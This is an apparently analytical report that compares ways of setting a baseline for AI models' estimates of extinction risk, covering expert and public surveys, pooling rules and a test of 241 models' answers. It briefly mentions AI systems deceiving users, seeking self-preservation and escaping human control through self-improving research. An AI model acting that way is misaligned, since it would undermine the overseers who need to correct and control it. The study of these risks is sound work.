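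How weak this evidence is depends on how likely a field of worried specialists would be to form if AI were safe. Suppose someone starts with a 5% estimate for an extinction-level outcome, and thinks the field had a 90% chance of forming if that outcome is coming and an 80% chance if it isn't. Learning that the field exists should raise her estimate only to about 5.6%. If she thinks the field had just a 20% chance of forming in the safe world, because few capable people would have found the arguments convincing, her estimate should rise to about 19%. Critics who make the selection argument assume something like the first case, but rarely defend that assumption.

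People who study volcanoes or epidemics often choose their subject because they think it is dangerous, and few people discount their warnings for that reason. This is a reason not to discount safety researchers' warnings either, but specialists in volcanoes and epidemics can check their beliefs against past eruptions and outbreaks, so an exaggerated fear has a good chance of being corrected. Safety researchers can run experiments on current models, which can show that a system deceives its users, but they have no past AI catastrophes to check their beliefs against.

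The reply also applies to machine-learning researchers, on the other side of the comparison. Someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone has a good reason not to spend a career making it more capable. These researchers may therefore be less worried than an equally knowledgeable group that hadn't chosen to build AI.

A stronger reply is that people may enter the field mildly curious and become alarmed as they learn how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers. A single survey can't distinguish this from selection, because under either explanation the people who know most about AI safety would be more worried than everyone else.

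For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew several terms from AI safety. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (correlation −0.23). Only 15% of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans, agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

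Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true, but the correlation between unfamiliarity and scepticism is weak evidence for it. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who knew the terms well and were far more worried than the others, so they alone might account for much of the correlation. Even among the rest, worried people have more reason to read about AI safety.

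The survey also included an experiment that could, in principle, separate the effect of studying AI risk from the effect of who chooses to study it. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different readings had similar effects.

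If a few minutes of reading had made people much more worried, that would have supported the view that study causes concern. The lack of a clear effect is much less informative, because only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each, and a short excerpt is a poor substitute for years of research. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' eight-week project are more relevant. They studied the arguments at length and still barely changed their estimate, which counts against the idea that anyone who studies the subject carefully will become alarmed. However, the organisers had chosen them for their scepticism.

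Following people over time would provide better evidence. Researchers could ask applicants to safety fellowships for their estimates of AI risk, then ask again two years later, including applicants who were narrowly rejected. If accepted and rejected applicants started with similar estimates and only the accepted group's rose, the likely cause would be studying the subject or spending time with worried colleagues. If both groups started high and stayed there, selection would be the better explanation. Researchers would also need to keep surveying people who leave the field, because if everyone who becomes less worried leaves, those who remain will be worried even if study usually reassures people.

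Even clear evidence that studying AI risk makes people worry wouldn't show that the worry is justified, because people can pick up mistakes as well as good arguments from their colleagues.

### Panels that reach beyond the safety community

Another approach is to recruit people who work on many kinds of AI risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, see a summary of what everyone else said, and can then revise their ratings. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to famous colleagues, and the repeated rounds help separate real disagreements from misunderstandings. This study had three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

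The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. For each risk in their area of expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take extra measures against AI risks ("business as usual"), and then assuming that governments and organisations would take practical, cost-effective ones.

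| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical efforts, only five were above 10%, though none fell below 5%.

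These figures concern far smaller disasters than the estimates of extinction do, though they look much more alarming. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already caused more damage than that each year. LEAP's experts estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity would die, which is about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. Their median was 1% by 2030, even if AI progressed rapidly. If a model gave a 20% chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe by 2030, its estimate could match the Delphi panel's or overstate the risk twentyfold relative to LEAP's, depending on the definition of "catastrophe".

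No one can combine the 24 figures into one estimate of AI risk either, because the risks overlap and share causes. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but these risks aren't independent. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the overall chance, and they warn against inferring it.

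The panel was broader than the summit's guest list, since it included people from government, industry, risk management and AI ethics, but the selection argument still applies. The team recruited participants from its own database, through referrals and professional networks, and through a public self-nomination form. Participants then rated only the risks they knew about, so privacy specialists, for example, rated privacy risks. If specialists exaggerate the dangers they study, the ratings for every risk will be exaggerated. The team could have measured this effect by asking a random subset of the panel to rate risks outside their fields.

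All participants were asked to choose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of participants. A model that tells users "the experts" see one particular danger from AI as the greatest is therefore overstating how much they agree.

The interviewers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) deliberately looked for disagreement. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and earlier participants, whom they asked to suggest people who might disagree with them.

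The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research. If each system can design a better successor, progress might accelerate until humans can't follow or control it. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. A common reason was that it would speed up every other danger.

This is a large majority, but it measures concern, not probability. The participants had also agreed to spend up to an hour discussing this particular risk. Claude, Anthropic's model, sorted the transcripts into the categories behind the study's charts, including a chart of how seriously participants took the risk. It would be better for a person to recode the transcripts before anyone judged Claude against them.

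The interviews are more useful for explaining why groups disagree. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched progress overturn one objection after another, and that their managers encouraged discussion of the risks. Academics said their culture rewards criticism, and that talk of runaway progress can damage a person's reputation. Some participants said "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptics added that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

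### Company staff

People who work at AI companies have a unique claim to be the baseline because they see models before release and know how quickly their own work is changing. This advantage may grow, since half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use. However, inside knowledge is mostly about what AI can do, which is only part of what an estimate of catastrophe depends on.

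Staff also have a financial stake, which could bias them in either direction. Fear of AI can bring regulation, lawsuits and lost customers, which gives employees a reason to play the risk down. But saying that AI is powerful enough to end the world can also make a product sound valuable. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' suspicion that Anthropic and OpenAI are using such warnings to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would protect them from competitors.

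The warnings came in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans. According to GDN Online, he also called the risk from existing models low and was worried about what future systems might become if they began to improve themselves.

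Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within ten years. Anyone who accepts it must put the chance of an extinction-level outcome at any time above 10%, so a model that answers 10%, as models tend to, understates the risk relative to him. But his figure may be less exact than it sounds. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

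According to the same article, many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or calculated marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. If the fear were marketing, one would expect staff to sound more worried in public than in private. Coxon says executives and senior researchers instead soften their language for the press and express fear in private. But this is only one person's account, and he had just resigned in protest. Bensinger's 2021 survey offers a little more evidence. The OpenAI staff who replied gave a median of 26% on his second question, at a time when the company was worth far less and they had no audience to impress. But there were few of them, and Bensinger had asked only people who worked on long-term risks.

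Former employees could help to separate inside knowledge from financial interest, because they keep much of the knowledge after they stop drawing a salary. The interviews included four former employees, who had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was, but four is too few to draw a conclusion from. A larger group could still be biased, because some people keep their shares when they leave and others, like Coxon, leave because they are unusually worried.

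### Why signatures are not a sample

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees, warns of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human understanding or control. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, as well as many ordinary researchers. The statement doesn't quantify the risk, so it doesn't make up for the small samples in these studies.

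A petition, unlike a survey, doesn't record how many people disagreed or didn't reply. An employee who didn't sign may reject the statement, fear for her job, or never have seen it. If 20,000 people were eligible to sign, the 1,171 who did would be about 6% of them, and the rest might nearly all agree with the statement or nearly all disagree.

The signatories also had different reasons for signing. In the comments published with the statement, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" in which survival depends on slowing down. Laura Weidinger of Google writes that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should introduce it deliberately and in the public interest. Someone could agree with Weidinger while putting the chance of extinction close to zero, so we can't assume all 1,171 signatories expect a catastrophe.

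Individuals' public estimates have a similar problem, because alarming ones spread more widely. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. A colleague who puts the risk at 0.5% has little reason to post about it, and newspapers have little reason to report it if he does. The figures people do volunteer cover almost the whole range. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, at less than 1%. A model could support nearly any conclusion by choosing whom to quote.

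Public statements can still show that someone holds a view. If a model's output stated that nobody building AI takes extinction seriously, Hubinger's post alone would disprove it. But the post can't support a claim about what most of his colleagues think. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, made such a claim when he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the companies differ from the wider profession, where Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference. An outside organisation could check with an anonymous survey that puts the ESPAI's questions to a random sample from the companies' staff lists.

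## Public opinion polls

Polls of the general public routinely use random samples, unlike surveys of AI company staff. Pollsters telephone random numbers or write to random addresses, so people who already worry about AI are no more likely than others to be invited. The main weakness of these polls as a baseline is that pollsters rarely ask for a probability.

### The main polls of 2025 and 2026

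In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to "come true at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% chose "very likely" and 34% chose "somewhat likely", a total of 53% after rounding. The other 47% chose "not very likely" or "not likely at all".

Several more polls followed in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, asked "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own. Some of the 73% who were concerned about survival may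 therefore have had human misuse in mind.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

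Two other polls asked about the end of humanity in different words. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a mid-September Politico poll that asked 2,064 adults to rate the size of the risk. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran around the start of June.

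| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk that AI destroys humanity is "significant" or "almost certain" | 37% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | It is very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

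A writer could cite the first row as evidence that few Americans fear extinction, or the last row as evidence that most do. Changing opinion probably doesn't explain the spread, since the 53% result came before the 27% result and other polls suggest that views of AI were getting worse over that period.

### What holds across wordings

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI. He used only surveys with random samples, which excludes YouGov's polls because they use opt-in panels that anyone can join. To show how opt-in polls can mislead, he cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed. Careless or joking respondents can make a rare opinion look common, and they may account for some of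 the 20% who told YouGov that AI was "very likely" to destroy humanity.

| Survey, 2026 | What people judged | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or good | nearly 40% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Harm or good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg, June and July | Effect on the United States over ten years | 42% | 17% |

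In the fifth survey, by Ipsos in October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". More people were negative than positive in all five surveys, but the ratio varied from nearly six to one at Pew to about 1.6 to one at Quinnipiac, partly because Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% of people chose. The surveys therefore support a model's claim that more Americans are negative about AI than positive, but not a claim that the ratio is five to one.

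A few years ago, polls disagreed even on whether more Americans expected AI to do more harm than good or the reverse. In January 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 41% expected more harm and 9% expected more good. In April of that year, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 31% expected more harm and 48% expected more good. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile machines.

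### Why "concerned" and "likely" are not probabilities

Roser also writes that most Americans "believe there is a risk" to human survival, citing the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned. That is fair if a risk means any chance above zero, but the figure doesn't show how large people think the chance is. Rethink Priorities points out that people's stated concern may reflect how probable they think the outcome is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel, or some mixture. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at 20% might be unconcerned because they see no point in worrying.

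Answers to the Yahoo/YouGov poll suggest that people use "likely" loosely, even though it sounds closer to a probability. In the poll, 61% thought it likely that "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it anymore". So at least 24% called both predictions likely, although it is hard to see how both could come true. Either these people didn't use "likely" to mean a chance above one half, or they didn't read the questions closely.

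The same poll asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, and 47% said mostly negative. So fewer people expected AI to be bad for humanity than thought it likely to destroy humanity. Some of the difference may arise because 13% answered "not sure" to the question about effects, an option the list of predictions didn't include.

We can't work out the public's median probability from the 53%. Slightly more than half of respondents were on the "likely" side, so the median respondent was just past the line between "not very likely" and "somewhat likely", but the poll doesn't show what probability people attach to that line. If they draw it at 50%, the public's median is about 50%. If they draw it at 5%, because a 5% chance of the end of humanity strikes them as rather likely, the median is about 5%, the same as the machine-learning researchers' in 2023.

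People's priorities also suggest that they don't mean by "likely" what a forecaster would. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters called extinction likely, and 25% called it likely but did not list AI as one of their top two issues. So only about 2 in 27 of those who called extinction likely, or 7%, listed AI, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did. Some of the others may have thought extinction was centuries away or that politics couldn't prevent it, but if the group literally believed it was likely, more of them should have listed AI.

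These polls therefore can't show whether a model that answers 10% is above or below the public. A tester can give the model the pollster's question and answer options and see which one it picks, but that measures only whether it uses words the way the public does. Pollsters could fix this cheaply by asking the same people for both a word and a number, which would show the range of probabilities each word covers.

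### When people give numbers or deadlines

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It recruited 2,407 people online and adjusted the results to match the adult population. The median was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. A model's estimate of 1% would therefore match the most common answer but be far below the median.

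The 15% is three times the researchers' median in 2023, even though the researchers' question was broader. However, the college graduates surveyed alongside the XPT gave a median of 2% for the same event by the same date, also answering as a percentage. They were better educated than the general public, and ChatGPT's release may have changed people's minds, but these factors probably don't explain a sevenfold difference. Rethink Priorities expected the answers to be "very susceptible" to the wording and response options, and the "1 in X" experiment supports this. Rethink Priorities also notes that 66% of adults in its April poll thought extinction from AI "not at all likely", whereas only 13% answered zero in June. The June question covered a longer period, but the difference still suggests that many people who would dismiss the risk in words will give a positive number.

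The deadline in the question also makes a large difference to the answers. From the April poll of 2,444 adults, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of the population thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. A YouGov poll at about the same time set no deadline, and 44% called it very or somewhat likely. The two polls offered different answer options, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap between 22% and 44%. But the rise from 9% to 22% came from the same people using the same scale, and consistent answers could not be lower for the longer period. A model that reports the 53% from 2025 should therefore include the words "at some point in the future".

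Public rankings of threats may make a better baseline than public probability estimates. In a 2024 survey of 1,452 British adults, Rethink Priorities asked people to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or similar weapons and 9% AI. In 2023, YouGov had offered a list of causes, and about 17% picked AI. Listing AI may have nearly doubled its share, but nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and asteroids ranked above it in both surveys. A model that named AI as the leading threat would therefore have differed from British opinion at the time.

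### Which public

Most of this evidence is American, and Americans are unusually negative about AI. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans thought AI's current effect on society was negative and 10% thought it was positive, while most called it mixed. By contrast, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future.

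These surveys are about general feelings, and opinion about extinction might vary less. When pollsters asked people to name likely causes of extinction without giving them a list, about 7% of Americans, 9% of Britons and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI. But all three countries are rich and Western. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of mostly American and British research, cautions against generalising to the rest of the world.

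A model used worldwide can't match all of these publics at once. It could match public opinion in each user's country, which makes sense for questions about what people there want their government to do. But the probability of human extinction doesn't depend on where the user lives, so the model's estimate shouldn't either. An average over the world's population would avoid this problem, but no government answers to the world's population as a whole.

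The model's users are another possible baseline, and their views also differ from the public's. In the spring of 2023, YouGov found that 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Yet in YouGov (2025), 51% of weekly users expected AI to affect society positively, compared with 26% of all Americans. A model that matched its users instead of the public might therefore sound more worried about extinction but more optimistic about AI's effect on society.

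### Before and after September 2026

The polls changed little after the warnings of September 2026. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in day-to-day life. The share expecting more harm went from 55% to 53%, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 63% told Pew AI was advancing too quickly in a study published by June, compared with 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC. Because the pollsters and wordings differ, this comparison could miss a small change, but probably not a large one.

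Opinion had already worsened before September. Semafor reports that the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026. Gallup ran the 2026 survey in May.

Fear of extinction may have followed a different course, since a question about daily life wouldn't necessarily measure it. The longest series comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found 46% of 20,810 adults very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% that November and 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It then rose to 43% in June 2025. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are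 increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The large change among liberals took place over three years, so we can't attribute it to one month's news.

A model's training can't capture changes in public opinion that happen after it ends. A model trained on polls from 2023 may report that conservatives are slightly more worried about extinction than liberals, which was true then but is now wrong by a wide margin. A model should give the date of any poll it cites and search for newer ones when it can. A fair test of a model without search would use polls from before its training ended.

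Public concern is an unstable baseline for judging a model's own estimate of the risk. A model that sounded as concerned as the public in April 2023 would have seemed too worried by late 2024 and closer to correct again by June 2025, even if its answers had stayed the same. To keep it in line with the public, developers would have to retrain it to follow the news, whether or not the news contained any evidence about the danger.

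### What the public has standing to decide

The case for using public opinion as the baseline is strongest for judging whether a given chance of an AI catastrophe is worth accepting and what governments should do, because the public would bear the consequences. Whether a chance is worth accepting also depends on what people value. Engineers can estimate how often a dam will fail, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide how much a town should spend to make failure less likely, or whether the people living below the dam should have to accept the risk. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher has no special authority over whether faster medical progress is worth a 1% chance of disaster. Public opinion is a weaker baseline for how likely a catastrophe is, because the likelihood doesn't depend on what people think and most people have no special knowledge of it.

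The public's answers on policy are also fairly consistent. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of respondents to a summer 2026 survey, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

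Support for stronger measures, such as a pause, depends more on the options a poll offers. Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing and continuing, and 48% chose to pause and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred to slow down. Most Americans therefore seem to want slower development.

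One objection is that people can express support in a poll without giving anything up. In June 2026, 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, which suggests that the broad preference for regulation was not very strong, at least at that time. A model that described the public as demanding urgent action would have overstated the strength of that preference. The public still has standing to judge, because how much priority to give a problem is also a judgment about values.

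A more serious objection is that policy preferences depend partly on factual beliefs. Someone may want a pause because they think extinction is likely within ten years, and would change their mind if they thought the chance was one in a million. They are entitled to a say in how much risk to accept, but that gives their estimate of the risk no special authority. Policy polls usually record only the final preference, so they can't show how much it would change if people were better informed.

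Whether someone thinks AI is developing too fast depends on both factual beliefs and values, which are hard to separate in the answer. It depends on how quickly they think AI is improving, what they expect that to cause, and how much disruption they think the benefits are worth. Respondents may also have different dangers in mind. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own.

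About three quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. The gap may partly reflect values, since Republicans were more likely to consider economic growth and competition with countries like China highly important. It may also partly reflect beliefs about the danger. In a September poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

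The 64% figure may be too low because of what the public believes about the pace of AI progress. In LEAP, members of the public expected slower progress in software work than experts did. If people who already think AI is moving too fast learned that experts expect it to move even faster, more of them would probably object.

A model that says AI is developing too fast agrees with most Americans, but a tester can't mark that answer as correct or incorrect. A better poll would supply the facts and ask only for the judgment. It could describe what AI might be able to do by 2030, with the likely benefits and a stated chance of catastrophe, and ask whether that pace would be too fast. Varying the stated chance at random between respondents would show how much risk people would accept, without relying on their own estimates of it.

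## How models' answers compare with each baseline

To judge whether a model's answer is above or below a group's, a tester first has to decide how to handle disagreement within the group. When AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers for the chance of an extinction-level outcome, their answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The tester can reduce such answers to one number or compare the model's answer with all of them.

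### Turning a divided group into one number

Pooling means combining many people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. Suppose five experts put the chance of some outcome at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The median of their estimates is 5% and the mean is 19.2%.

Another common rule works with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or o = p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the n experts' odds together and takes the nth root:

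O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The five experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 2.33. Their product is about 0.00000031, and its fifth root, O, is about 0.05. The pooled probability is O/(1 + O), which is 4.8%.

| Rule | Pooled estimate | If the lowest answer is 0% instead of 0.1% | A model's answer of 10% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | too high |
| Mean | 19.2% | 19.2% | too low |
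| Geometric mean of odds | 4.8% | 0% | too high |

Each rule has decent arguments for it. In large tests on forecasting questions that later resolved, the geometric mean of odds did better than the mean and the median, though none of the questions was about extinction. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean with the example of a listener who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. If exactly one expert is right, and the listener thinks both are equally likely to be right, the correct answer is the mean, 5.5%, rather than the geometric mean of odds, 3.2%. The median describes the typical member of the group and is not meant to be the best estimate of the risk.

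The geometric mean of odds handles survey answers of 0% or 100% badly, as the table shows. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the pooled probability 0% whatever the other four experts think. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and pushes the result to 100%. If a group contains both, the pooled probability is undefined. The researchers' answers included both, and at least one in twenty was 0%.

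An analyst can replace each zero with a small number, but the result depends on which number they choose. The five experts' pooled estimate is 3.1% if the zero is replaced with 0.01%, and 1.2% if it is replaced with 0.0001%. Someone who answers 0% in a survey may well mean "less than half a percent", so the analyst would be inventing the most influential number in the calculation. For large surveys, it seems better to report both the median and the mean, and to treat a model whose answer falls between them as not clearly too high or too low.

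### Comparing the whole spread of answers

No single number shows how much a group disagrees, so some comparisons use the full distribution of human answers. This practice comes largely from OpinionQA, a set of poll questions built by Santurkar and colleagues. They gave a model a question with lettered answer options and recorded the probability it assigned to each letter as the next piece of text. They then dropped the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which gave them a distribution to compare with the public's.

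With N ordered options, the formula for W, their measure of how many steps answers would have to move on average, is

W = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |Fₙ₋₁ − Gₙ₋₁|, with n = N

where Fₖ is the share of the model's answers at option k or below, and Gₖ is the same share for people. They chose it because many other measures ignore the order of the options. If everyone picks "a great deal", such a measure would rate a model that picks "a fair amount" as no closer to them than one that picks "not at all".

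Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2022 or earlier. Each of the 60 demographic groups they examined gave answers closer to those of the American public as a whole than any of the models did. OpenAI's most recent model at the time usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues describe their dataset as a probe and warn developers against optimising models to score well on it.

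The same distance works for estimates in percent. When both sets have the same number of answers, it is the average gap between answers in the same position after each set is sorted from low to high. A model that always answers 5% matches the median of the five experts, but the gaps are 4.9, 4, 0, 15 and 65 points, so its average distance from them is 17.8 points. Another model that answers 0.5%, 2%, 8%, 25% and 60% when asked five times has a median three points above the experts' median, but its average distance from them is only 3.9 points. Comparing only medians would favor the first model, even though its answers don't reflect the experts' disagreement.

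Later researchers have applied the approach to many more surveys, including the European Social Survey and a German election study. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this work, reports that models' answers persistently fail to match the distribution of human answers. Some newer studies also measure errors in the centre and spread separately, because a single distance can't show which is wrong.

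*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) compares four models' answers about attitudes to AI with those of more than 10,000 of the respondents to a spring 2024 survey across the European Union. Each model was given a description of one respondent at a time and answered the survey from that description. Answers ran from 1 to 4, with higher numbers more favourable to AI. The comparison uses the mean bias (the model's average minus the real average), the ratio of the two standard deviations, and W.

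On broad attitudes to AI, Gemini 3 Flash's average was within 0.01 of the real one, but its answers had only 78% of the real spread. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average was within 0.07, and its answers had 54% of the spread. Grok 4.1 Fast's average was too low, and its answers had 133% of the spread. On specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring staff or dismissing them automatically, all four models overstated Europeans' hostility by 0.26 to 0.69 points. So a model can describe the public's general view of AI fairly well and still exaggerate public opposition to particular uses.

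D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also trained ordinary statistical models on the real answers. These reproduced the averages almost perfectly but had only about half of the real spread, for a reason that applies well beyond this survey. If Y is a person's answer and X is what we know about the person, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The total variance in people's answers is the variance between the averages for different types of people, plus the average variance within each type. A method that predicts the average for each type leaves out the variance within types. So if a chatbot's estimate of extinction risk is something like an average of what people have written, we should expect chatbots' estimates to cluster in the middle even though people's are scattered.

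### What 241 models answered

Kauk's results fit this expectation. On 6 November 2026, he sent the ESPAI's general question to the general-purpose models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to models from many developers. He asked for a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause and a short explanation. The models had no web access, and the 3,330 calls cost about $35 in total. His analysis included 241 models from 33 developers.

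| | Models, November 2026 | Researchers, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 3.5% | 0% |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| 95th percentile | 15.8% | 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The typical model's estimate was twice the researchers' median, but at least 95% of the models gave estimates below the researchers' mean. Someone could therefore cite this table to claim either that models overstate the risk or that they understate it. The difference in spread is much harder to dispute, because the researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'.

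The models agree partly because Kauk averaged five runs for each model, which reduces noise. His reliability figures suggest that single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only about a quarter of the standard deviation among researchers. A user who asks chatbots from three companies will probably get similar numbers and may take them for independent confirmation. Three researchers picked at random would be much more likely to give her different numbers and so show her that the question is open.

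Price made the clearest difference to the estimate. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) to 13.2% at $16. More expensive models are usually more capable, so Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability. People who pay for the best models may therefore get estimates nearly twice as high as those who use the cheapest get, though both figures lie between the researchers' median and mean estimates.

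Newer models didn't give higher or lower estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released from then on. The upper ends of the newer models' 90% intervals were higher, however, which indicates more uncertainty in each answer than the probability alone shows.

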